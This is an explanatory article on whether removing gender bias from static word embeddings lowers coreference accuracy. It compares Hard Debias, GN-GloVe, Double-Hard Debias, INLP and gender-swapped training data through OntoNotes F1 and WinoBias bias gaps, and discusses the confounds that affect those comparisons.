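# Does removing gender bias from word embeddings lower accuracy? Measuring the cost on coreference benchmarks

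## Word embeddings, coreference and the two scores being compared

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word in a computer program. Programs learn these vectors from large amounts of text. Along with the meanings of words, the vectors pick up associations between gender and words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse" or "engineer". Since 2016, researchers have published methods for weakening those associations, called debiasing. Because debiasing could also damage the vectors, researchers usually retrain a coreference system, which works out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing, on the changed vectors. They then compare its scores for accuracy on ordinary text and for gender bias with those of the original system.

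### Gender in static word embeddings

Most of this work concerns static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe compute the vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and the differences between vectors tend to capture relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so simple arithmetic can solve analogies.

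The same arithmetic also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." with "homemaker". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found this in a widely used set of word2vec vectors, each 300 numbers long, trained on Google News text. They took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" as an axis and measured how far each occupation's vector points along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", while maestro, skipper and protege lay furthest towards "he", followed closely by philosopher and architect. Ten crowd workers rated how stereotypical each occupation was, and their ratings agreed moderately well with the positions on the axis (a rank correlation of 0.51). GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web put the occupations in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81),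 so the pattern was not limited to one corpus or algorithm.

Some gendered associations are part of a word's meaning. "Brother" should lie closer to "man" than to "woman" because a brother is male. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore separated gender-specific words from gender-neutral ones, and their method, Hard Debias, subtracts a single gender direction from the vectors of the neutral words only. They aimed to reduce bias while keeping the embedding useful, and they tested usefulness on the vectors themselves with standard word-similarity and analogy tests. The coreference check is more demanding because it tests the vectors as part of a larger program.

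### How a coreference system uses the vectors

NLP-progress, a website that tracks results on language benchmarks, illustrates coreference with this sentence: "I voted for Obama because he was most aligned with my values", she said. The correct answer puts "I", "my" and "she" in one group, which refers to the speaker, and "Obama" and "he" in another, which refers to Obama. Researchers call each phrase a mention and each group a cluster or entity.

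*End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced the system that debiasing papers usually retrain. The system represents each word by combining a 300-number GloVe vector, a 50-number vector from an older collection, and the output of a small learned component that encodes the word's letters. A recurrent neural network then processes each sentence in both directions, so that each word's representation also reflects the words around it.

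The system next considers spans, which are runs of up to ten consecutive words. It represents each span by its first and last words in context, its length, and a weighted average of the words inside it. The head word, such as "factory" in "a Bangladeshi garment factory", tends to get the most weight. The average uses the input vectors rather than the recurrent network's contextual versions of them, so changing the embedding of "nurse" directly changes the representation of "the nurse".

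Each span *i* receives a mention score, *s*<sub>m</sub>(*i*), for how likely it is to be a mention at all. The system discards low scorers, keeping at most 0.4 spans per word of text. It then compares each surviving span with up to 250 earlier ones, the candidate antecedents to which it might refer back. The score for linking span *i* to an earlier span *j* is a sum:

*s*(*i*, *j*) = *s*<sub>m</sub>(*i*) + *s*<sub>m</sub>(*j*) + *s*<sub>a</sub>(*i*, *j*)

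The last term measures how well the two spans fit together. Every span also has a dummy antecedent, which stands for "no earlier mention" and always scores zero. The system links "he" to the candidate with the highest sum, such as "Obama", if that sum is positive, and leaves "he" unlinked if all the sums are negative. Chains of linked spans form the final clusters.

Training adjusts the network so that correct antecedents become more probable, but it leaves the GloVe vectors unchanged. This makes the system convenient for the check, because a researcher can swap in debiased vectors, train again and compare the results without training altering the vectors being tested.

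When Lee and colleagues removed the GloVe vectors altogether, the score on their development data fell by 2.4 points, from 67.7 to 65.3. The older vectors and the letter component remained and presumably made up for part of the loss. The drop gives a rough idea of how much bad vectors could lower the score, though distorted vectors might in principle do more harm than absent ones. A method that alters one aspect of GloVe may well lower the score by only tenths of a point, so the check has to be able to detect a difference that small.

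### OntoNotes F1

The accuracy score comes from OntoNotes, a corpus of real text in which human annotators have marked coreference. The English part covers newswire, magazines, broadcast news and conversation, telephone calls, web pages and a translation of the New Testament. Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2012), in *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task*, set the division of the corpus and the scoring rules that researchers still follow. There are 2,802 documents for training, 343 for development (choosing settings and comparing designs) and 348 for the final test, which the system does not see in training. Annotators had to split long transcripts into parts, so the 348 test documents come from 222 original texts. The test documents contain about 170,000 words and 19,764 mentions of 4,532 entities.

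Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), reported here on a scale of 0 to 100. Coreference has no obvious unit to count as one answer, and three metrics each use a different one.

MUC measures how many of the necessary links between mentions the system found and how many of the links it made were correct. A cluster of three mentions, for example, needs two links. B-cubed scores each mention by comparing the cluster the system put it in with its true cluster, then averages over all mentions. CEAF scores entities by pairing each of the system's clusters with at most one true cluster, choosing the pairing with the greatest overlap and giving no credit for unpaired clusters.

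The Obama sentence shows how far the three metrics can diverge. Suppose a system puts all five mentions in a single cluster, treating the speaker and Obama as one person. MUC recall is perfect because every true link is present, and MUC precision is 75% because three of the system's four links are right. B-cubed recall is also perfect, but its precision is only 52% because each mention shares a cluster with mentions of the other person. CEAF can match the single cluster to only one of the two people. The middle column below gives the resulting scores, calculated by hand for illustration, and the last column gives the 2017 system's published test scores.

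| Metric | What it counts | F1 with all five mentions in one cluster | Test F1, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | Links | 85.7 | 75.8 |
| B-cubed | Mentions | 68.4 | 65.0 |
| CEAF | Entities | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Average | | 68.0 | 67.2 |

OntoNotes F1, which many papers call CoNLL F1, is the plain average of the three scores in the bottom row, (75.8 + 65.0 + 60.8) / 3 = 67.2. The average for the one-sentence example is close to this only by coincidence, since one sentence is not comparable to 348 documents. But the example does show that an answer can confuse the only two people in a text and still score respectably. Pradhan and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no particular use of coreference in mind, and they said a specific application might call for different ones. Debiasing papers generally report only the average, so readers can't tell whether a fall of 0.3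 could be a fall of 0.9 in one metric with the other two unchanged.

Newer systems score much higher than 67.2, and NLP-progress lists one at 81.0. But papers on static embeddings have kept using the 2017 system, so their baselines are in the mid to upper 60s.

### WinoBias and the bias gap

The second score comes from WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences that Zhao, Wang and colleagues wrote for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). Each sentence mentions two people by their occupations and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. The 40 occupations come from US labour statistics, and each counts as male-dominated or female-dominated depending on the share of women in it. For example, women make up 2% of carpenters and 95% of secretaries. The dividing line is close to 50%, so salespeople (48% women) count as male-dominated and editors (52%) as female-dominated.

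*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives this example: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A paired sentence replaces "he" with "she". In both, the pronoun refers to the physician, since having too many clients is a reason to hire help. The "he" version is pro-stereotypical because most physicians in the statistics are men, and the "she" version is anti-stereotypical. A system that relies on gender associations will get the first right but may link "she" to the secretary in the second.

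That pair belongs to Type 1, where grammar allows either reading and only knowledge of the world can show which is right. In Type 2, sentence structure is enough to identify whom the pronoun refers to. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" must be the physician, because the pronoun would be "himself" if it referred to the secretary. Zhao and colleagues expected systems to do better on Type 2, and papers usually report the two types separately.

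The bias gap is the score on the pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on the anti-stereotypical ones. It averaged 21.1 points of F1 across the three systems that Zhao and colleagues first tested. A system passes when the two scores are equal on both types. Researchers still use the measure. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), for example, applies the same subtraction to current language models, with accuracy in place of F1.

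Papers tend to report the gap between the two scores as "Diff", an absolute value, so a system that scores two points higher on anti-stereotypical sentences looks the same as one that scores two points higher on stereotypical ones. The gap can also close because the lower score rises or because the higher one falls. For example, scores of 75 and 50 could become 75 and 75, or 50 and 50, and only the first would be a good result. Zhao and colleagues also said that the test can show that a system has gender bias, but not that it is free of it.

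The sentences are also artificial. Researchers wrote them from two templates, and they look little like the news and conversation in OntoNotes, which the systems train on. The documentation for the copy of *WinoBias* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, warns of grammatical problems and incorrect or ambiguous labels. It also lists eight files of 396 sentences each, for a total of 3,168, eight more than the paper reports. Eight extra sentences matter little when the gap is 20 points, but the faulty labels could matter once a method has reduced the gap to one or two.

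### The argument that debiasing is free

The usual argument that debiasing removes bias without lowering accuracy is based on these two scores. After debiasing, the bias gap on WinoBias shrinks, often by a lot, while OntoNotes F1 barely changes, typically by a few tenths of a point.

Zhao and colleagues reasoned this way when they combined debiased vectors with gender-swapped training data, reporting that they had removed the bias "without significantly affecting" results on existing benchmarks. Later papers on new embedding methods followed the same pattern. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) describes its OntoNotes score as comparable to the original's, and *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) describes its own as on a par with the baselines. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) is the most explicit, inferring from a comparable score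 that the method "preserves the utility of word embeddings". In *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021), OntoNotes scores even rise slightly after debiasing.

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with identical embeddings but different seeds (the numbers that fix those random choices) give somewhat different scores. Zhao and colleagues ran each method only once on the test data, so we can't tell whether a change of 0.3 in either direction comes from the embeddings or from chance. Even a small difference isn't evidence of no difference unless the researcher set a margin, the largest acceptable loss, before seeing the scores.

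Even if the difference in overall F1 is negligible, a system could have become noticeably worse at following women through a text. Pronouns of every kind make up about 39% of the English test mentions in OntoNotes. Only some of these are "he" or "she", and fewer still refer to someone whose occupation the text gives. Zhao and colleagues also found that over 80% of the entities referred to by a gendered pronoun were male, so errors on women have less effect on the average.

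It is unclear whether the two scores can show if there is a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because they come from different test sets and each comparison usually covers one method at one strength. It is also unsettled what should count as lost accuracy. Debiasing often lowers the score on pro-stereotypical sentences, but *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) suggests that the original vectors scored high there because of unwanted gender cues rather than any real ability to resolve coreference. If so, part of the measured loss comes from removing a shortcut that happened to give the right answer.

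## What debiasing removes from the vectors and how accuracy could suffer

Along with stereotypes, debiasing may remove information that a coreference system needs, such as the fact that a mother is a woman. The risk depends on what the method takes out of the vectors. Some methods subtract a single direction and others remove dozens, while gender swapping changes the training text and leaves the vectors unchanged.

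### Hard Debias: subtracting one direction

Hard Debias starts by finding a direction in the embedding that represents gender. One pair of words is not enough to find it reliably. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, so the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" reflects those uses as well as gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John. They subtracted the midpoint of each pair from both of its word vectors, then took the first principal component of the resulting differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Scaled to length 1, this is the gender direction, **g**.

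The dot product **w**·**g** multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. It measures how far a word's vector **w** points along **g**, and Hard Debias subtracts exactly that much of **g** from every gender-neutral word:

**w**′ = **w** − (**w**·**g**)**g**

Here is the calculation with made-up vectors of three numbers instead of 300, where **g** = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and **w** = (0.2, 0.6, 0.7):

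- **w**·**g** = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6
- (**w**·**g**)**g** = (0.36, 0.48, 0)
- **w**′ = (0.2 − 0.36, 0.6 − 0.48, 0.7 − 0) = (−0.16, 0.12, 0.7)

The dot product of **w**′ and **g** is zero, so the word no longer leans towards either gender along this direction. The third coordinate hasn't changed. But the subtraction removes everything in the vector that lies along **g**, including any information other than gender.

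Real vectors change much less than this one, in which gender makes up nearly two thirds of the length. Across 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, where every vector has length 1, the average component along **g** was only 0.08. Subtracting a component of that size turns a vector by less than five degrees, so most of what the embedding records about "nurse" or "engineer" should survive. That fits the tests Bolukbasi and colleagues ran on the vectors themselves, where scores for word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points.

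The subtraction also shortens the vector, from 0.94 to 0.73 in the example. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale it to length 1, while *Double-Hard Debias* omits this step as unnecessary. The choice should hardly matter in the coreference check, because the 2017 system rescales its GloVe vectors to length 1 anyway.

Hard Debias makes the vectors in a pair such as grandmother/grandfather identical except along **g**, so that a neutral word such as "babysit", which used to lie much closer to "grandmother", is equally close to both. This can erase real differences in meaning. For example, one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who gave this example, also offered a softer version of the method with a setting that balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities.

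For coreference, a bigger risk is misjudging which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377. They then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words from the embedding's full vocabulary of three million. The classifier's F1 was only 0.63 on words from the smaller vocabulary, so the longer list probably has a fair number of errors. If the classifier labeled "abbess" as neutral, for instance, Hard Debias would remove information that helps a system link "abbess" to "she". Some words have no right label, such as "nursing", which can mean either a profession or breastfeeding.

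Even with a perfect list, the method removes statistically useful associations, such as the one between "nurse" and "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that such associations might help in some applications, but still recommended the debiased vectors because the original ones risk amplifying stereotypes.

### GN-GloVe: keeping gender in one coordinate

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* objects to Hard Debias because errors in the word list carry over into the vectors and because some fields, such as medicine, need the gender information that the method removes. The paper proposes GN-GloVe, which trains vectors from scratch and reserves the last number in each, *w*<sup>(g)</sup>, for gender. In a vector of 300 numbers, the first 299 form **w**<sup>(a)</sup>, which should be neutral.

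Training looks for the vectors that make the following sum as small as possible:

*J* = *J*<sub>G</sub> + λ<sub>d</sub>*J*<sub>D</sub> + λ<sub>e</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub>

- *J*<sub>G</sub> is the ordinary GloVe objective. It is small when the dot product of two words' vectors, plus an offset for each word, is close to the logarithm of how often the words occur near each other.
- *J*<sub>D</sub> pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition in the last coordinate. One version adds up *w*<sup>(g)</sup> over each group and takes minus the distance between the two totals, so a wider gap lowers *J*. Another pulls the male words towards 1 and the female words towards −1.
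- *J*<sub>E</sub> covers the neutral words. It averages the differences between paired male and female words in the first 299 coordinates to get a gender direction **v**<sub>g</sub>, and adds up (**v**<sub>g</sub>·**w**<sup>(a)</sup>)² over all neutral words. This is zero only if no neutral word points along that direction.

The weights λ<sub>d</sub> and λ<sub>e</sub> set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first, and both were 0.8 in the published experiments. Training re-estimates **v**<sub>g</sub> at the start of each pass through the data.

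A researcher can then use the whole vector or drop the last coordinate, a variant that papers write as GN-GloVe(*w*<sub>a</sub>). The whole vector still carries some stereotypes, because "doctor" and "housekeeper" lean towards different genders in the last coordinate even though both are neutral by definition. Dropping that coordinate removes this difference, along with much of the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Some gender information may remain in the other 299 coordinates, because *J*<sub>E</sub> penalises only neutral words and nothing in the objective stops "mother" and "father" from differing there too. A coreference system may therefore still be able to match "mother" with "she".

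Accuracy could also suffer because the extra terms compete with *J*<sub>G</sub> and because retraining changes every vector, including those of words that have nothing to do with gender. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, accuracy on two sets of analogies fell from 70.8% to 68.9% and from 45.8% to 43.7%, while Hard Debias left both unchanged. However, agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose on five of six test sets. These mixed results make it hard to predict whether a coreference system would do better or worse with these vectors.

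### Double-Hard Debias: removing a frequency direction first

Word frequency also shapes an embedding. Common and rare words tend to occupy different regions even when their meanings are similar, and this can distort the gender direction. An experiment in *Double-Hard Debias* doubled the sentences containing "boy" in the training text and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". The proposed remedy is to remove a direction related to frequency before applying Hard Debias:

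1. Subtract the average vector from every word, and compute the principal components of the result as candidate directions.
2. Take the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, remove one candidate direction from their vectors, and apply Hard Debias.
3. Sort the 1,000 words into two clusters by similarity alone, and count how well the clusters match the words' original leanings.
4. Repeat this for each candidate, and choose the one whose removal makes the match worst.
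5. Remove that direction from the whole embedding, then apply Hard Debias.

For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the procedure picked the second principal component, and for word2vec it picked the eighth.

The procedure selects a direction by how well removing it hides gender, without checking that the direction mainly encodes frequency. Earlier research found that an embedding's leading components largely encode frequency, and that removing a few of them can improve results on several tasks. But a leading component accounts for much of the variation among words and may hold other information. Frequency itself could also help with coreference, for instance in telling a rare proper name from an ordinary noun, though nobody seems to have tested this.

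The tests on the vectors themselves gave mixed results. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 61.6% on grammatical analogies and rose from 80.5% to 80.9% on analogies of meaning. When a program grouped words into categories such as foods and animals, the score fell by 4.5 points on one dataset and rose by 4.0 on another. *Double-Hard Debias* describes these results as showing no significant degradation, but tests whose scores move by about four points in both directions are too imprecise to rule out a small loss.

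### INLP: removing many directions

The methods so far assume that one direction captures most of the gender in an embedding. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) found that gender is spread over dozens or even hundreds of directions, many of which nobody would think to list by hand. Its method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), finds these directions automatically. INLP trains a linear classifier, which scores each word by a weighted sum of its coordinates, to recognise gender-leaning words. It then removes the directions the classifier relied on, trains a new one on what remains, and repeats until no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

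Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers on 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors. Because there are three classes, each round can remove up to three directions, so 35 rounds remove between 35 and 105 of the 300 dimensions. A linear classifier distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% afterwards. Removing ten directions learned by INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten based on hand-picked pairs such as she/he left it at 80.7%.

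The vectors still contain some gender information, though. A small neural network, which can combine coordinates in more complicated ways than a linear classifier, recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A coreference system is also a neural network, so it might be able to use gender information that linear classifiers can't detect.

INLP poses a greater risk to useful information than the other methods. It makes no exception for words that are gendered by definition, so "mother" goes through the same projection as "nurse". It also disturbs more of the embedding. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compares it with a single projection along the line between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning one. The single projection reduced a linear classifier to 50.6% accuracy on two classes, a level INLP took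 14 rounds to reach. Among the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words, 120 neighbours in all, the single projection changed 8 and full INLP changed 43.

The difference was also large for given names. INLP changed 56 of 66 neighbours, while the single projection changed 24. Of the new neighbours under INLP, 46 were not normally spelled names. This matters for coreference because news stories contain many names, and the information that Mary is usually a woman's name helps a system identify whom "she" refers to.

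INLP seemed to improve the vectors on SimLex-999, a standard test of word similarity, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed that the gain had little to do with gender. Their single projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average correlation of 0.478, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447. Most of the gain therefore came from having fewer dimensions, so a higher similarity score after debiasing isn't good evidence that the method kept everything useful.

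Removing many directions can also lower accuracy on a practical task. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP in a system that predicts people's professions from short biographies, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0% with averaged word vectors and from 80.9% to 75.2% with BERT, a contextual model. It rose from 78.2% to 80.1% with simple word counts. The two runs that lost accuracy used 150 and 300 classifiers, far more than the 35 rounds on GloVe. They suggest how much heavy use of INLP can lower accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about the version that a coreference check would use.

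According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), each projection also shortens the vectors, and repeated projections eventually reduce them to nothing. The 2017 coreference system undoes this up to a point by rescaling the vectors, but rescaling also magnifies whatever is left, including noise.

### Gender-swapped training data

Gender swapping changes the text that the coreference system is trained on. Zhao and colleagues first replaced people's names in OntoNotes with codes, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to his house". They then asked crowd workers to rewrite gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and extracted rules from the edits, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". "Her" can become either "him" or "his", so they used its part of speech to decide. They applied the rules to the whole corpus to make a second copy, where the example became "E1 went to her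 house", and trained the system on both copies.

The vector for "nurse" still leans towards "she" after swapping. But the training data now contains every link between a noun and a gendered pronoun twice, once with each gender, so the system is less likely to rely on that leaning. Vector debiasing limits the information available to the system, while swapping changes how the system learns to use it. The two methods can therefore work together, and Zhao and colleagues combined them.

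Swapping can itself lower accuracy. The test text has the same imbalances as the original training text, so a system that has learned to ignore them misses some answers it would otherwise have guessed correctly. The swapping rules can also produce nonsense. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a review of debiasing methods, gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". Replacing names with codes also removes information, and this step alone lowered the 2017 system's development score by 1.3 points, from 67.7 to 66.4. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the whole loss from a combined treatment to debiased embeddings.

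### How large a loss is plausible

Word vectors mainly give a coreference system information about which words are similar. The 2017 system compares two spans partly by multiplying their representations coordinate by coordinate, which helps it connect "a fire in a Bangladeshi garment factory" with "the blaze". But Lee and colleagues found that it also wrongly linked "the flight attendants" to "the pilots" in a story about a labour dispute, probably because the vectors for "attendants" and "pilots" are close together, and they said that the system often relies too much on similarity. A method that changes similarities could therefore break correct links and prevent wrong ones, so F1 could rise or fall.

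Lee and colleagues found the 2.4-point drop without GloVe when they removed one part of the system at a time and scored each version on the development documents. The Turian vectors in the table are the older set, with 50 numbers per word, from a 2010 paper by Turian and colleagues.

| Part removed | Development F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | |
| Distance between spans and their width | 63.9 | 3.8 |
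| GloVe vectors | 65.3 | 2.4 |
| Speaker and genre | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| Weighting of words within a span | 66.4 | 1.3 |
| Character network | 66.8 | 0.9 |
| Turian vectors | 66.9 | 0.8 |

The 0.3-point loss typical of debiasing papers is small next to a score of 67, but it is an eighth of the 2.4 points that GloVe contributes. The separate losses from removing GloVe, the Turian vectors and the character network add up to 4.1 points. Removing all three together would presumably lower the score far more, since the system would then have almost no information about which words are in the text.

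If all 300 dimensions of GloVe contributed equally, each would contribute 2.4 / 300 = 0.008 points. Hard Debias, which removes one direction, would then lower the score by about 0.01 points, and INLP, which removes 35 to 105, would lower it by 0.3 to 0.8. This estimate is rough because the dimensions surely don't contribute equally. English pronouns agree with gender, so the gender direction probably helps a coreference system more than an average one does. But for Hard Debias to cause a real loss of 0.3 points, that direction would have to contribute nearly 40 times the average, even though the method leaves words like "mother" and "he" their gender. That is possible, but if Hard Debias shows a loss of this size, it makes sense to suspect chance first. A loss of 0.3 points with INLP would not be surprising.

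### What retraining can make up for

Retraining lets the coreference system recover in several ways, the simplest of which is adjusting its weights. If a debiasing method doubled one coordinate of every vector, the first layer of the network could halve the matching weights and compute exactly what it did before. It could also undo a rotation of the whole embedding, or any other reversible linear change. For the same reason, Ravfogel and colleagues note that such a transformation can't hide gender from a linear classifier. After retraining, any drop in the score should therefore mostly reflect lost information. Without retraining, the system would also lose accuracy because its weights no longer fit its inputs.

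A retrained system can also recover the lost information from other sources. The character network processes the ending of "waitress", and the recurrent network processes the words around a name. In the training documents, "mother" and "she" appear in the same cluster, so the system can learn that link for common words as long as their vectors remain distinguishable. It has fewer examples to learn from for rare words, but these also have little effect on the average score. The system can relearn stereotypes from the same documents, which is one reason to combine debiased vectors with gender swapping.

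The Turian vectors are another possible source of gender information. If researchers replaced only GloVe, every system they tested still had this second, unaltered set of vectors. Zhao and colleagues say they replaced the GloVe embeddings with debiased ones but don't mention the Turian vectors. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* and *Double-Hard Debias* don't mention them either. The code page that Zhao, Zhou and colleagues published for GN-GloVe confirms that they used the 2017 system, but doesn't show whether they changed the Turian vectors. The Turian vectors probably stayed as they were, since debiasing them would have been an extra step worth reporting.

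If so, the published comparisons probably understate what the debiased vectors lost, and may also understate the reduction in bias, because the Turian vectors could supply some of the missing information. The effect is probably modest, because the Turian vectors add only 0.8 points when GloVe is intact, but the published losses are even smaller.

Later systems can also retain gender information after their static vectors are debiased. Lee, He and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference*, used two sets of GloVe vectors, one for the head words of spans and one for the recurrent network, and added contextual vectors from a language model called ELMo. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested debiased static vectors in that system and stated that the ELMo vectors were unaltered, so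 gender information remained available.

Researchers who use the 2017 system can avoid the ambiguity by debiasing both sets of vectors. For example, Ioannides, Jadhav and colleagues (2023) applied a gender-direction method to two sets of GloVe vectors in *Compressed models for co-reference resolution*. Researchers could also remove the Turian vectors from both the original and debiased systems. That would lower both scores by about 0.8 points, but the difference between them would then depend only on GloVe.

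## Making sure only the embeddings differ

The coreference check compares a system that uses the original vectors with one that uses the debiased vectors. If the two systems differ in any other way, the change in F1 combines the effect of that difference with the effect of debiasing. The published losses are so small that details that seem too minor to mention can create or hide a loss of that size.

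### Matching the vectors

The baseline and debiased vectors should be trained on the same text. This is easy with methods that edit finished vectors, such as Hard Debias, because the researcher can apply them directly to the baseline vectors. GN-GloVe trains its vectors from scratch, so the researcher also needs to train the baseline on the same text. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* trained both sets on the same 2017 copy of English Wikipedia with GloVe's default settings.

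In the GN-GloVe paper, the baseline without debiasing scored 66.5 on OntoNotes and GN-GloVe scored 66.2, a loss of 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues had reported a better-known score of 67.2 for the same system, using GloVe vectors trained on a far larger crawl of the web. Measured against that score, the loss would have been 1.0 points, but 0.7 of that would have come from the difference between the two baselines rather than from removing gender bias.

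The two files should also cover the same words. The 2017 system represents any word it can't find as a vector of zeros, so it loses information about missing words however good the debiasing method is. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, did much of their work on a small set of words from the Google News embedding. Comparing a debiased version of that set with the full original would measure the effect of the missing words as well as the effect of debiasing.

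Capital letters can cause the same problem. The Wikipedia GloVe vectors are all lower case, as *Double-Hard Debias* mentions in a footnote, so a program that looks up "Mary" or "She" exactly as written will find nothing. This lowers both scores if it happens in both arms, but if it happens only in the debiased arm, the drop looks like an effect of debiasing. Counting how many of the OntoNotes words each file covers would catch both problems before training.

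### Matching the training and scoring

Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of the network. They can affect accuracy far more than debiasing does. A version of the 2017 system in the AllenNLP software library left out information about who is speaking, used a simpler form of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and considered 100 candidate antecedents instead of 250. It scored 63.0, more than four points below the original.

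Most debiasing papers use the 2017 system's default settings for both the original and the debiased vectors. This is reasonable, though it may slightly favour the original vectors, because Lee and colleagues chose the defaults while using undebiased GloVe. Tuning the settings only for the debiased vectors would be worse. Researchers who want to tune should try the same range of settings for both sets of vectors and use the development documents to choose the settings for each.

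Both arms should also use the same stopping rule. The 2017 system trains for up to 150 passes through the data and stops early depending on its development score. The two arms can stop at different points, as long as the rule doesn't use the test documents. Both arms then need the same version of the scorer, run on the same documents.

Both arms also need to be trained with their own vectors from the start. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with a 2016 coreference system that adjusts its word vectors during training. Applying Hard Debias before training lowered F1 from 69.10 to 68.82, a loss of 0.28. Applying it after training lowered F1 to 66.04, a loss of 3.06, because the rest of the network had adapted to the vectors as they were before debiasing. Part of the larger loss may come from removing more bias. The average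 gap between the system's scores for linking an occupation to "he" and to "she" fell by 69% when debiasing came after training, compared with 15% when it came first.

The same experiment shows why the vectors should stay fixed during training. When Lu and colleagues applied Hard Debias before training and again afterwards, the second round reduced bias further, so training must have restored some of the gender associations. If a system updates its vectors during training, a good score may come partly from vectors that are no longer fully debiased. The 2017 system avoids this problem because it never changes its GloVe vectors.

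### The component table in the WinoBias paper

A paper that changes several things at once can still be informative if it reports them separately. Zhao and colleagues did this for their three changes to the 2017 system: placeholders for names (such as "E1"), debiased vectors and gender-swapped training data. The table gives their development scores and, for both types of WinoBias sentence, the bias gap calculated here from the published pro- and anti-stereotypical scores.

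| Changes to the system | OntoNotes F1 | Change from original | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Placeholders | 66.4 | −1.3 | 22.3 | 16.0 |
| Placeholders and debiased vectors | 66.5 | −1.2 | 7.9 | −0.9 |
| Placeholders and swapped data | 66.2 | −1.5 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 66.3 | −1.4 | 1.1 | −2.1 |

(For placeholders alone, the paper prints gaps of 21.3 and 16.1, which don't quite match its own scores.)

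Comparing the first and last rows suggests that removing the bias costs 1.4 points. But the placeholders account for 1.3 of them. The effect of the vectors is the difference between two rows that are otherwise the same, and there are two such pairs:

- without swapped data, 66.5 − 66.4 = +0.1
- with swapped data, 66.3 − 66.2 = +0.1

Swapped data lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in either case. The total change is therefore −1.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −1.4 points, and none of the loss comes from the debiased vectors. Adding them to the placeholders also greatly reduces bias, cutting the Type 1 gap from 22.3 to 7.9.

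It makes sense that placeholders lower accuracy, because a system can no longer determine whether "E2" is a man, a woman or a company. It can still match one "E2" with another, since Zhao and colleagues replaced names consistently within each document. An older system in the same paper, which relies on hand-designed features, lost 0.7 points in total, 0.4 of them from the placeholders.

The placeholders were needed only for gender swapping. They lower accuracy for anyone who adopts the whole package, but someone who only wants debiased vectors can leave them out, so the 1.4-point figure doesn't apply to that person.

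The table has no row that combines debiased vectors with real names, which is a reason for caution about the split. If debiasing damaged the vector for "Mary", the rows with placeholders would not show it, because "Mary" no longer appears in the text.

It is also unclear which debiased vectors Zhao and colleagues used. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose debiased vectors came from word2vec. If Zhao and colleagues used those instead of applying Hard Debias to GloVe, the +0.1 also includes the effect of switching from GloVe to word2vec.

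The first row has problems too. The paper repeats the score of 66.4 in a later table labelled as anonymized, so the development documents seem to have had placeholders as well. The 67.7 and the 66.4 would then come from different versions of the same text, one harder than the other.

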